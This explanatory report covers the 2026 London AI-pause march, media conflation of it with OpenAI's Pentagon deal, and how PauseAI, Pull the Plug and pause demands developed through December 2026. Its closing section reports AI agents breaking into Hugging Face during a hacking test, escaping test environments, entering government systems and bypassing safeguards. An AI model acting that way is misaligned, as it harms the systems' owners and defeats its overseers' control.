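PauseAI had expected the march to set a record, and on the day called it "the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI". Transformer described it more narrowly as the biggest in Britain.

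The London march does appear to have been the largest protest yet by groups like PauseAI. Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, recalled that only two men took part in the movement's first protest in the area, in the summer of 2023. One of them was Joseph Miller, now PauseAI UK's director. Members returned in the summer of 2025 to hold a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind, and about 60 people took part, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, counted protests in thirteen countries in all, but PauseAI UK says that London's have consistently been the largest, and its own had drawn fewer than 50 people until the spring of 2025.

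*One year of PauseAI UK* calls the London march "the largest AI protest in the world" in one place and the largest "focused exclusively on the risks of AI" in another. The first claim is much weaker if trade union strikes count as protests. In 2023 thousands of Hollywood writers and actors went on strike for months, and the use of AI in film and television was one of their main grievances. They were also striking over pay, so PauseAI can fairly say that those pickets were not specifically about AI. The later strike by video game voice actors is harder to dismiss because it was about AI. The second claim is easier to defend, though "exclusively" is not quite accurate, since one speech that afternoon was about Apple's prices.

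Miller told Transformer that the previous summer's "tiny protest" had been leading to this one, and that this one would look tiny beside what came next. PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 60 in summer 2025 to roughly 130 by the end of February. The group says it and Pull the Plug brought equal numbers, which would put its own share at about 150, close to the trend. But one marcher guessed from the online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. That would put PauseAI's share at about 75, hardly more than the summer before, and mean that nearly all the growth came from its new partners. The placards don't show which group people came with, because the organisers handed them out to anyone who wanted one.

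### What people thought of it

The Extinction Rebellion volunteer described the mood as thoughtful, "a collective intake of breath". Transformer's reporter saw early signs that the two kinds of AI campaigner could work together, but noted that the march was tiny by the standards of London protests.

Besides joking, Evans recalled that experts in the 1970s had said the silicon chip would leave almost everyone in Britain idle by 1999. Instead, he said, new technology had created more work than it destroyed. He thought people would always want to deal with other people, as viewers do when they choose a human weather presenter over a computer. The failed forecast is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of mass unemployment. But the preference for human company protects presenters much better than illustrators, whose readers never meet them. It also has no bearing on the risk of human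 extinction, which Evans did not try to argue against.

Two of the marchers were disappointed for opposite reasons. One expected superintelligence to kill everyone and wanted companies to stop making their models smarter, but was otherwise optimistic about AI. This marcher liked Fournes's speech but thought most of the others were poor, and felt that vague left-wing hostility to big technology companies had overshadowed the warnings about extinction. They would consider joining another PauseAI protest, but probably not one with partners they disliked. The other marcher wrote *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, which objects to the "doomer" rhetoric and also argues that it is futile to ask companies to welcome regulation when the economic system rewards them for avoiding it.

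Both marchers probably noticed the parts they disagreed with more than the rest. The speakers covered both subjects, and a coalition that completely satisfied one of these marchers would have lost the other. Another marcher worried about extinction had expected to feel conflicted but went home feeling pretty good about the day.

*Thoughts* also called it "a bit daft" to march past offices that were closed for the weekend, but a full-time PauseAI volunteer said afterwards that the real audience was the public, journalists and the politicians who hear from them. PauseAI UK later listed coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal. The marcher who had wanted more about extinction was waiting for such reports before deciding whether going had been worthwhile. It would have been if journalists wrote about extinction, but the marcher would regret adding to the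 crowd if they wrote about wicked billionaires.

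## Was the London march a protest against OpenAI's Pentagon deal?

The London march was not a protest against OpenAI's Pentagon deal, although a few people there talked about the Pentagon. PauseAI and Pull the Plug were recruiting for it before the deal existed, and neither group changed its demands when the news came. Several reports described the march as part of the backlash against OpenAI, and their readers could easily have concluded that hundreds of Londoners were protesting against an American defence contract.

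### What the organisers had planned

PauseAI's event page was online by 5 February, 22 days before Altman announced the deal. On the page, PauseAI asked the heads of AI companies to support a pause in principle and did not mention the Pentagon or any other military customer. Pull the Plug did not mention the military on its sign-up form either. It complained there that AI had begun to change "how we write, think, and talk to each other" without any decision by the public.

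PauseAI chose to start the march outside OpenAI weeks before the Pentagon deal, because the big companies have offices around King's Cross. The marchers went on to Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, which had no part in OpenAI's contract. Pictures of a crowd outside OpenAI the morning after the deal probably led some people to connect the march with the deal.

Trump's order against Anthropic came at 8:47 p.m. London time on Friday and OpenAI's deal followed overnight, so the organisers had a little time to adapt, but PauseAI's press release on Saturday mentioned neither. A spokesperson for Pull the Plug, quoted in the release, criticised politicians for giving AI "the power to change our lives and hurt children" when the public had no say. The spokesperson presumably meant British politicians, since the criticism followed a remark about AI in "every single aspect of British life".

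PauseAI may have written most of the release in advance. The dispute also fitted its campaign badly. People in San Francisco were thanking Anthropic, whereas PauseAI wanted to put more pressure on both Amodei and Altman. Anthropic was arguing about what the military could do with its models, and even if it had won, it could have gone on training more powerful ones. PauseAI UK also tries to stay strictly non-partisan, which is harder in a dispute that involves President Trump.

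The group did not link the march to the Pentagon deal later either. *One year of PauseAI UK* described the march as a success in bringing two kinds of AI campaigner together and did not mention the Pentagon, even though it was partly an appeal for money and a role in the backlash against OpenAI might have impressed donors.

### Who brought up the Pentagon

Transformer reported that Irina Tavera of PauseAI spoke about the dispute in one of the first speeches and stressed the dangers of autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether she mentioned OpenAI's deal, which was hours old, or just the pressure on Anthropic, which had been in the news all week. Her comparison with nuclear weapons brought her back to PauseAI's usual case for an international agreement.

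Outside Meta, a student of about 19 told the crowd that the Pentagon was building winged robots (presumably drones) "that can kill without human interference". Evans did not record him mentioning OpenAI or Anthropic. The subject predates the dispute, as the Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012.

One marcher also recalled someone at the march saying that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic had actually refused them and lost its government work. The marcher did not say who made the remark, but it may have been one of the speakers. Whoever made it had most likely confused Anthropic with OpenAI.

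Military AI had come up at PauseAI's protests before. At one outside OpenAI's offices in March 2024, a speaker condemned AI companies for violence against Palestinians. So a couple of remarks about the Pentagon at the London march are weak evidence that the deal had changed what the march was about.

Transformer's reporter had expected the dispute to come up in every conversation, but found that the people they asked "hadn't been following the drama". The reporter took this as a sign that the organisers had reached well beyond people who follow AI policy. The article doesn't say how many people the reporter asked, and a few marchers did know about the dispute. But if anger at the deal had brought many people there, a reporter asking about it should have found some of them. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, written by a marcher, complains about the speeches at some length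 but doesn't mention the Pentagon either.

QuitGPT called the San Francisco rally because of the deal, so everyone who came added to a protest against it, including some who knew little about the deal. A marcher in London who had never heard of the deal was adding to a call for a pause or for citizens' assemblies.

A commenter on Transformer's article wanted to see the same kind of movement "here", apparently meaning the United States. The commenter thought people there had paid more attention to the Anthropic and OpenAI "debacle" and that it had "spurred some movement". This is one person's impression, but it matches the difference between the two protests.

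### How reporters merged the protests

The clearest example is Landymore's article about rage at OpenAI, published on the technology site Futurism on 5 March. He began with the deal and the users leaving ChatGPT, then wrote that some people were now "latching onto the wave of anti-OpenAI sentiment" to make broader criticisms. After describing the San Francisco rally, he added that hundreds more activists had gathered at King's Cross to voice "similar critiques of the AI industry".

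That last phrase is accurate, but where he put it makes it look as if the London marchers had joined a wave that the deal set off. They marched three days before the San Francisco rally, and their organisers had started planning before that wave began.

The photograph above the article shows a young person with a sign at what the caption calls "a protest against OpenAI". It is credited to Loredana Sangiuliano, who photographed the London march, so it was probably taken there. Sangiuliano described the march in *‘March Against The Machines’ in London, UK* as a protest "against data centre expansion". Both descriptions are too narrow, though the second is more understandable because data centres came up often on the march.

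Platformer made a different mistake. It called the San Francisco rally the latest in a wave of anti-AI demonstrations "around the country", and cited a march by 200 people on Virginia's state capital against data centres and a march by hundreds past DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. It didn't mention that the second march was in London, so an American reader would have assumed that both were in the United States. Still, Platformer called the London march an anti-AI protest and did not attribute it to the Pentagon deal.

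The strongest claim came from a much weaker source, The AI Report's *Pentagon AI Partnerships Spark Controversy as Users Abandon ChatGPT*, which said that the feuds over military AI and OpenAI's deal had triggered "major London protests". The article reads like an automatic summary of an item in MIT Technology Review, and remarks that "the excerpt" gave no numbers for the users who left. Judging by the phrases it quotes, MIT Technology Review had covered the pressure on Anthropic, the deal, the departing users and the march together under the headline "AI goes to war". These events happened within days of one another, so it was reasonable to cover them together, but that does not mean that one caused another. The AI Report also credited MIT Technology Review with describing the deal as "opportunistic and sloppy", but Bloomberg reported that those were Altman's own words about how it looked.

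A journalist could start from military AI without making this mistake. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* opens with a strategy the Pentagon had announced in January, which promised an era of "American military AI dominance". Its writer compared the AI race with the nuclear arms race and presented the march as a call for similar regulation. OpenAI's deal appears only in passing, near the end. (The same sentence traces Anthropic's objections to the use of its models in strikes on Iran, but the contract dispute had begun the previous autumn.)

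The Pentagon story may also have drawn some attention away from the march. A full-time PauseAI volunteer wrote afterwards that the "wars on Anthropic and Iran" had diluted the coverage. This is plausible, because reporters who cover AI had a much bigger story that weekend, but the volunteer gave no count of articles.

The organisers probably gained something as well, since Landymore and Platformer were both writing about OpenAI and might not have mentioned the march otherwise. But each gave it one sentence, and neither said the marchers wanted a pause or citizens' assemblies. This coverage was not much use to the organisers, who needed people to hear their demands.

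### Counting London as anger at the deal

The distinction matters most when someone cites the march as evidence of how angry people were about the deal. The San Francisco rally drew perhaps 40 to 50 people. Adding the roughly 300 who marched in London makes the street protest look international and seven or eight times as large. Without London, the known street protests specifically about the deal were the San Francisco rally and chalking by an unknown number of people.

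Treating the two protests as one also misrepresents what would have satisfied the protesters. Cancelling OpenAI's Pentagon contract would not have met any of the London marchers' formal demands. Altman could have met PauseAI's demand, a promise to support a pause in principle, and still kept the contract.

Some people may still have decided to come because of the deal. PauseAI's page listed 92 people as going, while its side of the march may have numbered about 150. Last-minute anger at OpenAI could explain part of the difference, but so could friends who came along, passers-by who joined in and people who don't usually register for events. None of the marchers quoted by Transformer, Evans or Extinction Rebellion UK gave the deal as a reason for being there.

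The march is also not evidence that people in Britain did not mind the deal, since people who had not heard of it had no opinion of it. Others objected to military contracts and did not much care which company held them. The volunteer who described the march for Extinction Rebellion UK wrote that investors value the big AI companies, including Anthropic, for "pentagon contracts and sovereign wealth funds". On her view, there was no good reason to single out OpenAI and even less reason to thank Anthropic.

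### Autonomous weapons and public fear

Transformer wrote that the dispute could yet help build a broader movement. It cited new research by Social Change Lab, which found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Commons Social Change Library's *Social Change Lab UK* describes the lab as a British organisation that studies how protest movements affect public opinion and policy, and helps movements and their funders become more effective.

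Transformer had seen the research but did not report any figures, the sample size, the country or how the lab had compared the issues. The lab may have shown different groups of people different messages about AI and measured which message alarmed them most. Campaigners could use that result to decide what to talk about. Or the lab may have asked people which uses of AI already worried them, in which case the answers could partly reflect what they had recently seen in the news or in films. Neither method would show whether frightened people would join a march, unless the lab also asked them that.

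PauseAI UK similarly expects many people to be more motivated by "autonomous killer robots" or losing their jobs than by extinction, because those risks are already becoming real and are easier to imagine. It considers both to be serious problems in themselves and "a good stepping stone" towards worrying about extinction.

People's comments in London fit this less well. They often talked about data centres and their own work, and Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer avoided talking to a stranger about warfare because it seemed hard to explain. She may have been wrong, since "killer robots" is a simpler idea than a data centre's water use, and the lab's finding suggests she could have started with it.

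PauseAI would find it harder to use killer robots as an argument for its own demand, a pause on frontier models. A pause would stop companies from developing the more reliable systems that Amodei thought such weapons would need, so it could delay some of the weapons. But it would not prevent the Pentagon from putting existing AI into drones. People who joined because of autonomous weapons might reasonably prefer a ban on the weapons.

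## What became of the groups and their demands by December 2026?

Protests about AI continued in both cities after the 3 March rally, some much larger, but the Pentagon deal was no longer their main subject. Marchers in San Francisco called for a version of the conditional pause that PauseAI had asked for in London. London campaigners moved their protests from the companies' offices to Downing Street.

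### San Francisco after the rally

On Saturday 21 March, a campaign called Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some QuitGPT members joined the march. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic, where people had covered the pavement with messages thanking the company three weeks earlier.

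The campaign wanted the heads of AI companies to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Campbell reported that Michael Trazzi, who spoke for the campaign, thought a pause could be enforced once they had all agreed. Trazzi was most worried about AI that can automate AI research and so improve itself. He already had a link with the London campaigners, since PauseAI UK had held a screening in Parliament in October 2025 of his documentary about a proposed California AI law.

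A second march, on 11 July, went in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" and wondered who had paid for the marching band. The demand, by then a single sentence, was that every major lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". Sloan, a novelist, would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because this one had a concrete objective that the companies could conceivably meet.

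The sentence is simpler than PauseAI's version, which also required every country to take part and independent auditors to monitor the pause. It does not specify what would make a rival's pause credible.

The campaign's turnout did not keep rising. About two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a business software conference, on Thursday 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). A weekday morning is a bad time to draw a crowd, but turnout was low given how fast public worry about AI was rising that month.

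Protesters returned to OpenAI's headquarters in October as part of a nationwide action. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes a call for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful rules from Congress. The organiser, Irreplaceable, had asked people across the country to walk out on Tuesday 20 October. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including Stop the AI Race, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and the union National Nurses United, but not QuitGPT. In March the computer scientist David Krueger had told fellow protesters that he wanted a broad coalition against AI, and this list looks much closer to that than the few dozen people around him did.

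### PauseAI goes to Downing Street

PauseAI UK nearly ran out of money after the February march. It costs about £100,000 a year to run, and its international parent, which had paid for everything, could support it only until the end of June. An early appeal brought in about £5,000. The group also wanted to hold a conference in London within six months and, around the same time, a protest at least twice the size of the February march.

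In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to Pause AI within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Signing up takes little effort, so the figure is a much better measure of how far the message had spread than of how many people would march.

On Tuesday 15 September, the group demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street. Foot gave no attendance figure. He said the group wanted the government to force companies not to develop the next generation of AI, whereas IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described the demand more mildly as stronger safeguards for advanced AI. Joseph Miller, the group's director, thought his goal was easier than action on climate change because nobody would have to give up using energy.

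Miller had no doubt about what had brought in the new supporters. He said the group had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had said publicly that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within the next ten years at 10 percent, as Bright (2026), in *The anti-AI uprising is here*, recounted. (Foot's article gives 10 percent by the end of the decade, which seems to merge the two statements.)

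PauseAI's next large event was a rally on Saturday 21 November. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that around 1,000 people attended and that PauseAI called the rally its largest yet. The protesters demanded a formal moratorium on advanced AI until "verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls" were in place.

Mills did not say where the rally was. It was most likely in London, because PauseAI's London protests had consistently been its largest and the British branch had been planning a big one, but PauseAI has branches in many countries. The figure may be the group's own count, since it appears in a short article on a specialist AI news site, beside PauseAI's description of the event.

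If the rally was in London and the number is about right, PauseAI UK easily reached its target. It also beat its trend of doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the 300 people in February would have become a little over 700.

### The second March Against the Machines

Pull the Plug reused the name March Against the Machines for a march on Saturday 5 December. It called the march a "major national demonstration" and offered pay-what-you-can buses. By then the group had a team of five, a campaign in universities and a local group in London, which met three days before the march to make placards.

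Hundreds of people walked from BBC Broadcasting House to Downing Street behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Mills reported. Police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), a report in Telugu, describes the same route and heads, and says the marchers feared that AI would eliminate jobs and widen inequality.

| | 28 February | 5 December |
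|---|---|---|
| Organisers | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, with Assemble, Mad Youth Organise and Blaksox | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, according to Mills |
| Route | From OpenAI past Meta, Google DeepMind and Google to a church hall | From the BBC to Downing Street |
| Main demands | A pause in principle and binding citizens' assemblies | Regulation of AI, democratic oversight and limits on data centres |
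| Size | About 300 at its peak | "Hundreds" |
| Planned ending | A discussion of what world with AI people wanted | A people's assembly on the results of a citizens' assembly |

The second march may have been larger than the first, the same size or smaller, since "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. It was clearly not the kind of mass demonstration that fills central London, in spite of the buses and the help of Extinction Rebellion. (Extinction Rebellion's exact part is a little uncertain. Mills called it an organiser, Kumar wrote only that it took part, and Pull the Plug's own announcement said that Pull the Plug would lead.)

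The new route suited Pull the Plug better because the group had always addressed its demands to the government. The companies it marched past in February could not have met them.

The list of complaints had changed as well. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* covers misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. It says that AI is hurting women, racialised people and trans people in particular. People signing up could choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

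### Did PauseAI and Pull the Plug still march together?

Neither Pull the Plug's announcements nor the reports by Mills and Kumar name PauseAI as an organiser of the December march. PauseAI had held its own rally two weeks earlier, so the two groups seem to have stopped organising their largest events together.

The separate dates do not mean the two groups had fallen out. PauseAI UK preferred to hold protests around its own conferences, because people who sign up for a talk can easily be persuaded to join a protest too, and that alone could explain the dates. It had described the February coalition as a great success. Pull the Plug invited "any and all organisations and individuals concerned", so PauseAI's members were welcome, and some may have come.

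The two groups' demands had moved closer in one respect, because PauseAI's proposed moratorium now depended partly on democratic controls. But the groups needed each other less, since by the end of the year each could apparently expect to draw a few hundred people by itself, which neither could have expected in February.

### How close the companies came to a pause

Anthropic came closest to making the promise in writing. Sloan quoted a statement by the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on AI and society, which he had read shortly before the July march. In it, the institute said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it would help build systems for checking that developers everywhere had stopped. It added that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if such systems existed and other frontier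 developers verifiably did the same.

This has the same logic as the pause in principle, and Sloan thought the spirit of the marchers' demand "shines clearly through". But it falls short of that demand in three ways. The company wrote that it expected to pause, which is weaker than committing to it. The wording also allows the company to slow down instead of stopping. And the promise came from an institute, while the marchers wanted it from the chief executive.

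In February, PauseAI told its supporters that Altman and Amodei needed only a bit more pressure. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*.

But Amodei continued to oppose a general pause. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That rule addresses the danger Trazzi had described in March, AI that speeds up AI research. Seemingly, though, the company could keep training models by other means during the wait, and development would continue as before afterwards.

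Amodei could oppose a general pause in present conditions and still accept one if every competitor verifiably stopped. The marchers wanted him to say so himself, without qualification, and he did not do that in his November plan. Altman's support for the September call was not such a promise either. Hassabis's "I think so" at Davos came closer in one way than anything later, because he was answering almost exactly the marchers' question.

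The companies accepted much of the campaigners' reasoning, namely that development was going too fast and that nobody could safely slow down alone, but they did not accept the campaigners' remedy.

### What the British government did

On the day of the Downing Street protest, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told the annual congress of Britain's trade unions that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of AI. Foot reported that she also said the government was "ready to work with international partners". This was welcome to PauseAI, which wants an international agreement, but Haigh announced no negotiations and no law.

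*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that three weeks later the government still could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

MPs went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. The committee warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The gaps it identified in British regulation included controls on training, a "power to stop" and liability for harm. PauseAI UK had begun a campaign on liability earlier in the year. The idea that the state should be able to halt an AI company's work had now reached a cross-party report, although a power to stop one dangerous model is much narrower than a pause, and ministers do not have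 to follow a committee's advice.

### A citizens' assembly without the government

Pull the Plug's fallback had been a citizens' assembly without the government, and one had taken place by December. The group's *Let People Control AI* invited marchers to discuss the "people's mandate" from what it called "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI".

The announcement did not name the organiser, but it was probably House of the People, a project of Assemble, one of the groups behind the February march. *The People's Charter*, published by House of the People, lists an "AI Sitting" alongside the project's first sitting in July 2025 and links to a charter on AI. The project asks the public for donations towards the assembly, so it does not seem to have received the government funding that Pull the Plug had wanted.

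Its claim to speak for the public depends on how it chose its members. The first sitting had 85 citizen members and more than 1,000 "lottery applicants". If people had to apply before the draw, the draw was only among people who already liked the idea, and weighting by age or region would not fully correct for that. A minister who wanted to ignore the AI sitting could also point to the first one, which called for a wealth tax, a ban on corporate lobbying and an immediate arms embargo on Israel. That argument would probably work, though it would be unfair to the AI sitting's members if they were different people.

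The government is not known to have responded to the assembly. In December, Pull the Plug was still using its website to call on the government to fund binding assemblies and carry out their decisions, so ministers had probably not agreed to do so. A University of Edinburgh report had meanwhile recommended a permanent, properly resourced assembly on AI, according to Edinburgh Futures Institute. A government might accept that proposal more easily, since the assembly would make recommendations and leave the decisions to ministers.

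### QuitGPT's conditions

QuitGPT had promised to end its boycott only when OpenAI had met both its demands and someone had verified it. There is no sign that either happened. No one has reported a public commitment by OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to technology super PACs.

OpenAI says its contract already satisfies the second demand, on surveillance and weapons, but no independent party can confirm this without seeing the full contract.

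### Protests or warnings?

The campaigners had some success before the alarming events of the summer and autumn became widely known. Stop the AI Race grew from dozens of people in March to the low hundreds in early July, and the Anthropic Institute's statement also came before the September warnings. Protesters had already marched to Anthropic's office with almost the same proposal. They may have encouraged the company to put its view in writing, but Anthropic had its own reasons for holding it. Jack Clark, one of its founders, had often argued that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the models that already existed.

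From July onwards, other causes were much stronger. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. To explain why public trust in AI had suffered, the MPs' committee cited agents that had escaped from test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. The warnings Haigh mentioned came from the people developing the technology rather than from the protesters outside Downing Street.

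PauseAI UK had expected something like this. It reasoned that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about advanced AI, and that more people would reach that point as the models improved. On this theory, people become worried mainly because of AI progress itself, and the group's job is to be easy to find and ready to organise whoever turns up. What happened in September fits the theory well. Most of the new supporters would probably have become worried without PauseAI, but they would have had fewer groups to join.
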